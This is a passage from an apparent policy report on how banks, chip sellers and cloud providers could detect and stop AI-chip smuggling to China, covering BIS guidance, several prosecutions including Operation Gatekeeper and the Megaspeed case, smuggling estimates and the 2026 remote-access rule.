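If the bank cannot resolve the warning sign, BIS recommends that it refuse further transactions with those parties, since continuing could expose it to liability. One way to resolve the sign is to show that BIS licensed the export. BIS will not confirm to a third party that a license exists, so the bank has to ask its customer for a copy. This matters more now that BIS licenses some H200 sales to China, because even a bank that knew both the chip and the Chinese buyer would need the license to tell whether the sale was legal.

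Banks also report suspicions to FinCEN in confidential suspicious activity reports, and they mark those about export evasion with a key term so that investigators can find them. After receiving one, BIS may give the bank further information that establishes knowledge of a violation. The bank must then avoid financing or servicing the goods involved, if necessary by closing the account. BIS could use this to stop a smuggler's next payment without an OFAC listing, though the smuggler could move to another bank.

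Screening before payment is the third step, and BIS limits it to cross-border transactions likely to involve exports. For these, the bank should compare the names and addresses with a few short lists:

- people and companies to whom BIS has denied export privileges;
- military-intelligence bodies in China, Russia, Iran and seven other countries;
- companies on the Entity List that are subject to certain extra rules on foreign-made goods, or that BIS listed over nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.

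A bank screens only the names it learns in the ordinary course of business, such as the payer and payee in a payment message. BIS does not expect it to ask for more names, but it must not deliberately avoid learning them. A newly formed reseller would pass if neither its owners nor its address were on a restricted-party list. Because the fuller review happens after the payment, a smuggler's first purchase will usually go through, and the guidance is better suited to stopping the second.

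### Penalties and notices since 2024

When the guidance appeared, BIS had never publicly disclosed an action against a bank under General Prohibition 10, according to Global Trade Review. As of early December 2026, BIS still appears not to have penalized a bank under that rule. The recent cases BIS highlights in its annual report concern Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and people at the server maker Supermicro.

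The possible fines are large enough to worry a bank. Global Trade Review gives the civil maximum as $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, which would be $100 million for a $50 million server order. Individuals can face up to 20 years in prison. But BIS has never carried out the threat, so banks have little idea how much checking is enough. Some may drop customers or whole countries, as Almaraz expects, and much of the harm would fall on honest buyers in Malaysia.

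FinCEN does not appear to have issued a notice specifically on AI chips. Its November 2023 joint notice with BIS covers evasion of export controls worldwide and, according to FinCEN, focuses on advanced and critical technologies in general. BIS published guidance on AI-chip diversion in May 2025, but many of its warning signs, such as a data center that lacks the power or cooling for the chips it has ordered, are more useful to sellers than to banks.

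In *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, the law firm Morrison Foerster suggests two warning signs for banks. One is a payment from a company other than the recipient or end user named on the shipping documents. The other is a new company that starts making large cross-border payments soon after an export rule changes. A bank can check a company's age in its own files, but to spot a mismatch it needs the shipping documents, which do not come with an ordinary wire transfer.

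### Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper is the American smuggling case with the most detailed public account of payments. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (December 2025) reports that Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, received more than $50 million in wires that originated in China. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty.

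Hsu bought the chips from Lenovo, which sells Nvidia hardware in the United States. Court papers described by The Wire China give no sign that Lenovo took part in the scheme. In the first deal, in October 2024, Hao Global paid $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips. Hsu told Lenovo that the user was American, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the goods in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

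The second deal was easier to trace. On January 15, 2025, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 chips, which he said were for an AI company in Thailand.

Hao Global's bank could see money arrive from Hong Kong and the same sum go out to a computer company, a pattern that should interest any bank looking for front companies. But the bank had no reason to hold the statement naming a Thai user. Lenovo had that statement but, as far as the public account shows, did not know who had funded the deposit. Someone with both records would have seen that a Hong Kong logistics company was paying for a Thai company's chips, and could have asked why before the first shipment left in February.

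BIS agents stopped that shipment in Atlanta. The smugglers switched to warehouses around New York, where workers allegedly covered Nvidia's labels with the made-up brand "SANDKYAN" and sent the chips to Canada as "adapters". In early May 2025, agents received information about Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse, sent in an undercover officer, and then removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and offered the undercover officer a $1 million ransom, which an associate wired to an account the government controlled.

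Agents first stopped the goods at an airport, then found more through a tip about a warehouse. The ransom is the only payment they are known to have watched arrive. Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who pleaded not guilty.

### Other prosecutions

The remaining American cases are mostly allegations, and in most of them the first known warning also came from the goods or a seller.

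ALX Solutions, a Californian company, allegedly sent chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia until July 2025. Its founders set it up 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for those chips. According to Morrison Foerster, ALX received about $1 million from one company in China and more from other companies in China and Hong Kong, none of which were listed as receiving the goods. Both of the warning signs that Morrison Foerster suggests banks look for were therefore present. The known problem for ALX, however, was that it failed a BIS check in Singapore on where its goods had gone. Prosecutors announced charges in August 2025.

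In Florida, the defendants allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, whose name suggests a company that sells houses. They received more than $3.89 million in wires from China, according to the Justice Department. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that one American vendor took $2 million from Janford. A property company buying AI hardware with money from China is a clear warning sign for a bank. Yet prosecutors allege that 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted two later shipments, of 10 supercomputers and 50 H200 chips. The published accounts do not explain what first drew attention to the company.

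A seller's checks stopped the largest single order in these cases. In October 2023, one of three people working together allegedly used the names of Thai companies to order 750 servers for $170 million, including 600 with restricted chips. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the order failed because of one company's compliance controls. According to The Daily Signal, Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off law enforcement. The authorities did not arrest the three until March 2026, but none of the chips had left.

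The Supermicro case involves far more money. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the direction of a Supermicro executive and a sales manager. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China. Prosecutors accuse the defendants of showing auditors fake equipment in place of the missing servers. The executive, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Supermicro.

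Prosecutors say the buyer had far too little space to store or use what it ordered. BIS put its shipments on hold long before the March 2026 indictment. Public accounts do not reveal who supplied the $2.5 billion, though a sum that size must have passed through banks that could have asked about it. The case also weakens the argument for relying on sellers' checks, because the people accused of arranging the sales worked for the seller. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior manager at Nvidia, with illegally selling 130 of its B300 servers to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

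Banks may have contributed more than these accounts show. US law forbids disclosing that a suspicious activity report exists, so prosecutors cannot publicly credit one. Wire records helped prosecutors prove who had paid whom. No public record shows that a bank stopped a purchase of AI chips before delivery.

### What Chinese purchase records and trade data show

Researchers without access to bank records have looked for chips in documents left by buyers and shippers. C4ADS (2026), which published its fullest results in September, found that Chinese universities and research institutes obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, and concluded that they had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

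Both figures are minimums by design. C4ADS counted only chips that a document named, and its contracts cover about six months. Chips would not appear if the military buyer published no contract or the shipper wrote "computer parts".

The records also have weaknesses in the other direction. One purchase that C4ADS cites was a tender the university had not yet awarded. Some chips travel to Vietnam for legitimate testing, so a route alone does not prove smuggling. One Hong Kong importer, Profit New Limited, traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. If that day's trade is part of the $13.4 million, it accounts for almost two thirds of the total. Some high-value records lacked weights or freight costs, or gave suspiciously round values.

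For WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, Costello (2026) did a wider search, analyzing more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and identifying 374 companies that took part in acquiring advanced Nvidia chips.

Such records can reveal a payment that no American bank would see. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which is on the US export blacklist, paid a local supplier 874,700 yuan (about $123,000) for two H200 chips. Reuters found the record on the university's own website, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia H200 Chips in China*. General Prohibition 10 could in principle apply to the supplier's bank if the bank knew of a violation, but in practice BIS would be asking a Chinese bank to police a small domestic payment in yuan. The record also reveals little about how the chips got to the supplier.

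### How much smuggling these records miss

C4ADS's two totals add up to about $15 million, roughly 3 percent of the $510 million in the Supermicro indictment. Estimates of total smuggling are much higher. Grunewald and Fist estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, counts other chips as the number of H100s with the same processing speed. The roughly 7,000 chips that Hsu agreed to buy in the Gatekeeper case are about 1 percent of the 660,000.

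Epoch made the estimate in two ways. It added up alleged diversions abroad and scaled up the total to account for undiscovered cases. Separately, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell in a year. The results were similar, at about 530,000 and 700,000, which is some reassurance. But the first depends heavily on a guess that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of diversion, which Epoch based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second relies on a few press interviews with sellers.

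At the prices in Epoch's two biggest cases, about $15,000 to $18,000 for each H100-equivalent, 660,000 of them would cost $10 billion to $12 billion. That would be a large sum for a smuggling trade, but Nvidia's data-center business took in about that much every ten days in the quarter to October 2026.

For a bank, it matters whether a few large buyers or many small ones spent that money. Epoch's list of alleged diversions totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine tenths of them in two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. If large buyers do most of the smuggling, banks could concentrate on a handful of companies that suddenly spend hundreds of millions of dollars on servers. But prosecutors and journalists are more likely to find large cases, so the list probably exaggerates their share. An unnamed seller in China told *The New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips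 from him at a time. At the prices Lenovo charged Hsu, such an order would cost about $4.5 million to $7 million.

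## Megaspeed, a multibillion-dollar chip buyer with disputed funding

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, and it is one of the two cases that dominate Epoch's list. The United States has been investigating it since 2024 on suspicion that it sent restricted chips to China, and Singapore is also investigating it. Prosecutors had not announced charges against Megaspeed by late November 2026, and the company says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

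The main defendant in Operation Gatekeeper lied about who was buying his chips, whereas Megaspeed's group ordered billions of dollars of servers in its own name. The group also filed annual accounts and pledged equipment to a funder in an agreement that appears in company records, so an enforcer looking for suspicious payments would find it unusually well documented.

### Purchases and customers

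Megaspeed began as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state investors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. It separated from 7Road in 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including 136,000 GPUs. Crypto News Navigator traces that count to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. C4ADS gives the same total for 2022 to 2025, crediting Bloomberg and *The New York Times*, which reported that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia.

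Much of the equipment came from Aivres, the Californian server maker that also supplied Indosat. Trade data link Aivres to about $4.0 billion of imports by Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, according to Bollwerk's *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA*. Aivres has ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023.

Reuters later obtained internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which Mint summarizes in *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals*. The contracts cover $13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware, nearly three times the recorded imports. But Megaspeed may not have received everything it approved, and some of the largest entries were changes to an existing agreement.

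Megaspeed's best-known customer is Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, which rented computing power in Megaspeed's Southeast Asian data centers. Their relationship began in 2022, when Nvidia introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang, later Megaspeed's chief executive, according to The Information, as cited in Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Until the remote-access rule of November 2026, Alibaba could lawfully use chips in Malaysia that it could not import into China.

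Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling because its Malaysian data centers held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. When a BIS official visited one of the data centers in September 2024, some Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, according to Sky News Arabia's summary of a *New York Times* investigation. American officials suspected that Megaspeed might ship the equipment elsewhere after the inspection and that some chips had already gone to China, but they had no conclusive evidence. New equipment can also stay in boxes because a building is not ready for it. The contracts that Reuters reviewed do not identify the final users of the computing or show that any hardware went to China, and Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion.

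### Where the money came from

Megaspeed's balance sheet grew from $33 million at the end of 2023 to about $3 billion a year later. Almost all of the increase came from $2.9 billion of "refundable deposits", according to Benzinga, which summarized a May 2026 report by the short seller Culper Research. Culper had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall, so it stood to gain from damaging claims about Nvidia's customers. In the report, partly reproduced by Hedge Fund Alpha, Culper alleges that Alibaba secretly financed Megaspeed through "a series of apparent shell companies".

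Company records support part of that claim. On June 18, 2024, Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). Apex could claim the assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The pledge was still active in November 2026.

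One entry in the internal records, involving Apex, shows a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems. Another shows a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both work out at about $3.45 million per system, slightly more than the roughly $3.1 million Indosat paid for each rack of Blackwell chips. If these systems were similar racks, the deposit was enough to buy them outright, so it looks more like purchase finance than a few months' rent in advance.

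A person familiar with the matter gave a more ordinary explanation in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. Apex paid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies to reserve computing capacity, and took some of their assets as security. The source said such prepayments were common between data-center firms and their customers. This account agrees with Culper that Alibaba's money reached Megaspeed, but disagrees about whether that was improper. Culper's description of the arrangement as secret is only partly right. Neither company had publicized the connection, but company records showed Apex's ownership and the pledge.

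Proof that Alibaba funded the purchases would not establish an export violation. The rule in force at the time depended on where the buyer and its ultimate parent were headquartered, not on who financed them. Nvidia defended Megaspeed on the same ground, describing it as owned and run from outside China, "with no China shareholders". Culper pointed out that a company with no Chinese shareholders can still be funded with Chinese money.

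It is unclear who ultimately owns Megaspeed. Its registered owner is Swiftdata, a Singapore company whose sole director, Tan Yong Pong, is also Megaspeed's chairman and chief executive. When a reporter from The Straits Times visited Swiftdata's registered address in November, an interior design firm seemed to be using it, and the firm's co-founder denied knowing either company. C4ADS found a network of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. A 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office, citing a press report, stated that Megaspeed's executives mostly worked from China and that its chief executive lived in Shanghai. If so, BIS could have argued that Megaspeed was really headquartered in China and had needed a license all along.

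Singapore's authorities were firmer, saying that Huang had been chief executive, chairman and one of the main controllers, according to HK01, a Hong Kong news site. Police did not find enough evidence that she had made false statements when buying servers, but they decided that she had deliberately given false information to play down her role, and issued a stern warning. A bank that relied on the company's own description of its management could therefore have had the wrong person on file.

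### Who could have intervened

BIS was the first agency known to have suspected Megaspeed. After the September 2024 visit, American officials passed their concerns to Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia. In May 2025, BIS asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the following month it inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

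Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June, without waiting for a government order. Cotton wrote in his letter that Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia in the summer of 2025, but Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says it continued to buy chips. He also asked whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). One trade record shows an Nvidia circuit board going from Megaspeed to Speedmatrix in November 2025, but the group may already have owned it. The server makers mattered as much as Nvidia because Aivres knew the buyer, product and delivery address for each order it filled.

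Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed. RedState reports that they held Huang's passport for eight months while they sought American help in tracing server shipments. Two people familiar with the case described Washington's cooperation as limited. Missing shipment records may be one reason the police could not prove that anyone had lied to a seller. Singapore has since barred Huang from entering and is still investigating the company and six other people. Malaysia tightened its oversight of chip shipments in 2025, but there is no public record of action against Megaspeed's local subsidiaries.

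Public accounts do not name the banks that handled the deposits or paid for the servers, but they do name two with an indirect link to Megaspeed. JPMorgan and Citigroup lent $2.8 billion in 2025 to a data-center operator that did business with Megaspeed, according to The Information's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks*. A lender like this can demand a list of tenants before it pays out the loan. It has less reason to ask who funded a tenant's equipment, because the operator has to repay the loan either way.

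Bridge Data Centres, a landlord owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed as a tenant. Losing a building cuts off a company's power and cooling at once, while freezing its bank account might take weeks to have the same effect. But the tenant takes its servers when it leaves, so inspectors who knew where the chips were may have to find them again.

### The dispute over the Entity List

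In the CNBC interview about OFAC's powers, Bessent also said that Treasury, the State and War departments and the US Trade Representative had agreed for months that Megaspeed belonged on the Entity List, "but Commerce has the pen" (Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026)). On November 16, Commerce and Justice published a timeline of their investigation, but it did not mention the Entity List. The day before, Senator Maria Cantwell had written to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, accusing his department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

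Commerce may have delayed listing Megaspeed mainly because all new listings had stalled. The department had not added anyone to the list since October 2025, and The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that it had also held off listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. Investigators sometimes have good reason to delay a public listing, because it warns the suspect, but that can explain little of the delay after June 2025. By then, agents had interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive and Nvidia had cut the company off.

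Commerce listed Megaspeed on November 23, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. It also listed Swiftdata, Apex and four companies in Malaysia and Thailand, citing a "significant risk" that they were or could become involved in diverting chips. It gave no details of any violation by Apex. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous because Apex has never diverted advanced computing chips" and promised to pursue "all legal avenues". Its statement did not address how much Apex paid Megaspeed. One of the Malaysian companies, MSFusion, had denied any equity link with Megaspeed a week earlier, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. However, Megaspeed's 2024 accounts list MSFusion as a subsidiary.

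How much the listing adds is also disputed. McGuire objected that Commerce had left out a designation that extends the controls to more foreign-made goods, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. Under the November 19 rule, sellers already needed a license to send those chips to the Southeast Asian countries where Megaspeed operates. The listing's main effect is that BIS will presume against granting a license. It does not freeze any deposits the companies still hold.

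Congress is still looking into the case. Two House committees arranged to question Nvidia's chief executive under oath in the first week of December, partly about what the company knew about chip diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts space supercomputer amid scrutiny of Jensen Huang* (2026).

### What stopping the money would have done

The deposits were the best payments to stop. Megaspeed had a balance sheet of only $33 million at the end of 2023, so without its customers' money it could have bought perhaps ten of the systems in the Apex contracts. The payments were also very large, and Apex and Megaspeed were both in Singapore, where their banks could have asked what the money was for. But the truthful answer might have been that Alibaba was paying in advance to rent computers abroad, which was legal. No US sanctions program covered the payments, and banks had no rule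 to enforce by refusing them until November 2026. The money also may not have passed through New York.

Payments to Aivres would have been easier to freeze because the seller was in California. A freeze would have held up only the servers that had not yet shipped, so its effect would have depended on timing. Apex and Speedmatrix signed their agreement three months before BIS first visited the Malaysian data center, and by the end of 2024 Megaspeed already held $2.9 billion in deposits. A freeze order in autumn 2024, based on suspicion alone, could have stopped a large share of the purchases. By the summer of 2025, the government had questioned the company and obtained Nvidia's records, but much of the hardware had been delivered.

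Once the chips were delivered, blocking Alibaba's rent payments would probably have had little effect for some time, because Alibaba had paid so much in advance. Megaspeed still had to pay for space, electricity and staff, so blocking the whole company could have disrupted its data centers even if its chips kept working. It could also have halted new projects. In August 2025, two months after Nvidia's ban on chip sales, the seller of a site in Johor disclosed in a filing that MSFusion had agreed to buy it for 263 million ringgit for a proposed data center. The ban did not prevent that deal, but a bank might have by refusing to transfer the money.

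If any chips did continue to China, the last payments would have been the hardest to stop, because Washington had little power over a Chinese bank lending to a Chinese company. Reuters found records in a Chinese central bank credit registry showing that companies it connected to Huang had raised financing in China against $270 million of AI servers and computing modules (Saha, 2026, *Alice Huang-linked firms reportedly raised financing against $270 million in AI servers*). One of them pledged 252 modules to Ping An Bank for a $70 million loan in April 2026, so the lender knew what the collateral was, down to the number of modules. The records do not show how the equipment entered China, whether it contained restricted chips or whether any of it came from Megaspeed.

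## Payments for rented GPUs, from cloud providers to decentralized marketplaces

Alibaba's subsidiary paid Megaspeed and other companies billions of dollars in advance for computing. Most cloud customers pay smaller sums as they go, and how they pay determines what a bank or the provider can learn about them.

### How customers pay

A small customer can open an account on a provider's website, enter a card number and start a machine within minutes. The card company records the merchant's name, a code for its type of business, the amount and the date, but cannot tell whether the customer rented a GPU or stored files. The provider has the customer's email, billing and internet addresses, any of which a determined user can disguise. But customers rarely buy much AI computing by card. Large providers limit how many GPUs a new account can start, often to none, until the customer applies for more,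 and a big training job would soon exceed most cards' credit limits.

Established businesses usually receive a monthly invoice and pay it by bank transfer. The invoice lists machine types, hours and locations, but the bank may get only the invoice number and the total.

A customer that needs hundreds of chips normally signs a contract for several months or years and often pays part of it in advance. The provider checks the customer's finances because it may have to buy hardware to serve the contract. Its engineers also discuss with the customer how to connect the chips, so the provider learns far more about this customer than about one who pays by card.

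Resellers buy capacity in bulk and rent it out under their own contracts. The provider bills the reseller and may never learn who the users are. The users pay the reseller, whose bank may be in another country.

Providers also collect information about the work itself for billing and maintenance, including chip-hours, the type of accelerator, the network layout and power draw (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Software can use this information to guess whether a job is AI training. In one set of tests, the software was right 95 percent of the time across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Its accuracy also falls when a customer spreads the training over several providers.

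### The bill for a large training run

Suppose a developer that cannot buy advanced chips wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, ten times the level above which Americans may not invest in a Chinese AI developer. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If the job uses 35 percent of that speed, it needs:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.35 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 79 million chip-hours

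At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the developer would pay about $198 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis put one-year H100 contracts at about $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from about $1.70 the previous October. At $2.35, the bill would be about $187 million, and each ten-cent increase in the hourly price would add about $8 million. If the developer split the work evenly across 50 accounts over six months, each account would pay about $620,000 a month at $2.35 an hour, or about $1.06 million at $4.

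Neither sum would stand out at a bank if it came from an established software company. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, but no similar report covers ordinary transfers between companies. The payment would look odd if the customer had been formed recently, had no sales and received a matching transfer shortly before each bill. A bank that held several of the accounts might also notice that the same company was funding them, but if the developer spread the accounts across 50 banks, each bank would see only one.

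The $187 million would be easier to notice if it moved in a single transfer, for example from a parent company to the subsidiary that pays the bills. But that transfer might take place inside China, where an American enforcer would not see it.

Each provider would see an account running about 360 H100s continuously for half a year. No provider would overlook an order of that size, and it would almost certainly have a contract and a named contact. But an honest start-up might place the same order. Fifty similar orders serving one developer, about 18,000 chips in total, would be suspicious, but competing providers do not compare customer lists.

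According to Ansari, the main weakness of customer checks is that someone refused by one provider can divide the work among others. Ansari also describes a proposal by the researchers Egan and Heim under which providers would count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at data or code. If a customer split the work evenly among accounts at 50 providers, however, each account would reach only 2 percent of the total.

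### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes data centers and chip exporters look into who is renting the chips. It was released on November 16 and took effect three days later. A company needs a license to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, a "significant volume of computing power" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in that group, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cambodia.

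BIS measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The limit is 12 million TPP at one data center or across linked ones. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or five racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips would exceed it. If Indosat's 32 racks for INF Tech were GB200 racks, they came to nearly seven times the limit.

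In the example, two of the developer's accounts could use the same data center without passing the limit, but a third would exceed it. The developer could stay just below the limit at each data center by dividing the work evenly among 24 unconnected ones. Renting 757 H100s costs about $1.3 million a month at $2.35 per GPU-hour. Over six months, at the same utilization, they would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, or 4 percent of the planned run.

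#### Who has to ask, and what they keep

BIS expects a chip seller to obtain information about how a data center checks its customers, and to be able to produce that information. The checks must cover whether a person in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls any customer. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

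These checks can reveal smaller stakes than American banks must look for in a new company customer. A bank must identify each person who directly or indirectly owns 25 percent or more of the company, and one person who manages it, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). BIS's summary of the remote-access rule mentions no minimum stake and refers to "any direct or indirect ownership or control" from the restricted countries. But banks have years of practice and inspectors who review their work, while many data-center operators are starting from a contract and a company registration.

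The rule creates several kinds of record, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Katten describe:

- Sellers keep evidence of the data center's customer checks.
- Sellers using the exemption for US-headquartered buyers in the five newly restricted countries report each month to BIS. They name the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.
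- Suppliers that ship without a license tell the recipient in writing that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's approval.
- Suppliers relying on an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, give BIS the customer's name, the computing provided and the checks performed.

None of these records has to include the customer's bank or the source of its money. Payment details could help, because a new company in Singapore may have Singaporean owners on paper while a company in Shenzhen pays the bills. Applicants for H200 licenses have to give BIS the names of certain remote users, but under the remote-access rule the data center can keep the names in its own files.

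Customers cannot avoid the rule by paying someone else to do the training. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for the restricted companies. A bank could easily mistake a payment for such training for a software development fee.

#### What happens to existing rentals

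Data centers that were already renting more than the limit to restricted companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. After that they may not continue without one, and BIS threatens "future export restrictions" on those that do. BIS considers applications case by case. The owner or operator of a data center that begins such a service later needs a license even if the chips arrived lawfully.

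The threat of losing future chips matters most to an operator that wants to expand. An operator that already has all the chips it needs could keep renting them to a Chinese company for some time, although BIS could put it on the Entity List and cut off repairs and replacements. A bank might stop such a rental sooner by refusing to process the monthly payments. General Prohibition 10 would give the bank a reason to refuse only if it knew of the violation. Katten advises data centers to write audit, suspension and termination rights into their contracts, which would let an honest operator cut off a customer as soon as it discovers the customer's true owner. It also advises lenders to add export-control checks.

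BIS claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. It reads a 2023 control as requiring a data center to have a license for its chips if a restricted company, working remotely, accounted for more than half of their use. National Law Review mocks the claim as a new rule presented as an old one, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements "contestable". If BIS is right, Alibaba's use of Megaspeed's data centers may have been less clearly lawful than it seemed at the time. Nvidia has used a similar threshold, telling operators in November that at least 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

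### Cloud providers inside the United States

The remote-access rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data center, because those chips have not been exported. National Law Review points out that the rule's wording applies only to foreign data centers. An older proposal would have addressed American providers.

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for identifying foreign customers of American cloud providers, mainly because hackers were renting US servers to hide their location. The rules Commerce proposed three years later would have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would have had to record how each customer paid, including the bank, the card or account number, or the cryptocurrency wallet, and keep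 the records for two years after the account closed. They would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

With the payment records, an investigator who found one of the 50 accounts could have asked other providers to search for the same bank account or card. But Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. The proposed AI reporting requirement rested on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

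Ansari argues that Biden's order showed that reporting by cloud providers is workable. That seems generous, since the customer checks never took effect and nobody tested them on customers who lied. The order's threshold was also about 130 times higher than the remote-access limit. It covered clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, which would take roughly 100,000 H100s.

The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Representative Michael Lawler, would give BIS clearer authority by extending export controls to remote access. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, an Associated Press report (Tang, 2026), mentions no Senate vote. The bill will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

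The bill's fate could affect the new rule. BIS had supported the bill, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed new authority from Congress to control remote access. A data center that challenged the rule in court would probably cite that support. BIS would probably answer that it regulates the chips, which have always been subject to the EAR, and merely sets conditions on their use. No court has ruled on the question.

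### How decentralized marketplaces work

A decentralized marketplace lets owners of GPUs rent them to strangers and records the deals or payments on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single company controls. Three of the best known are Akash, io.net and Render, which differ in how much a company mediates between owners and renters.

Akash keeps the most on the blockchain:

1. The customer writes a file listing the GPU model, memory and other resources it wants, and the highest price it will pay. It posts the order to the ledger with a deposit.
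2. Owners' software reads the order and submits bids.
3. The customer picks a bid, and the ledger records a lease with both parties' wallet addresses and the price.
4. The customer sends its program directly to the owner's machine. The program never appears on the ledger.
5. The deposit stays in escrow, an account that the network's software controls, and pays the owner a little every few seconds. If the customer does not top it up, the lease ends and the owner stops the work.

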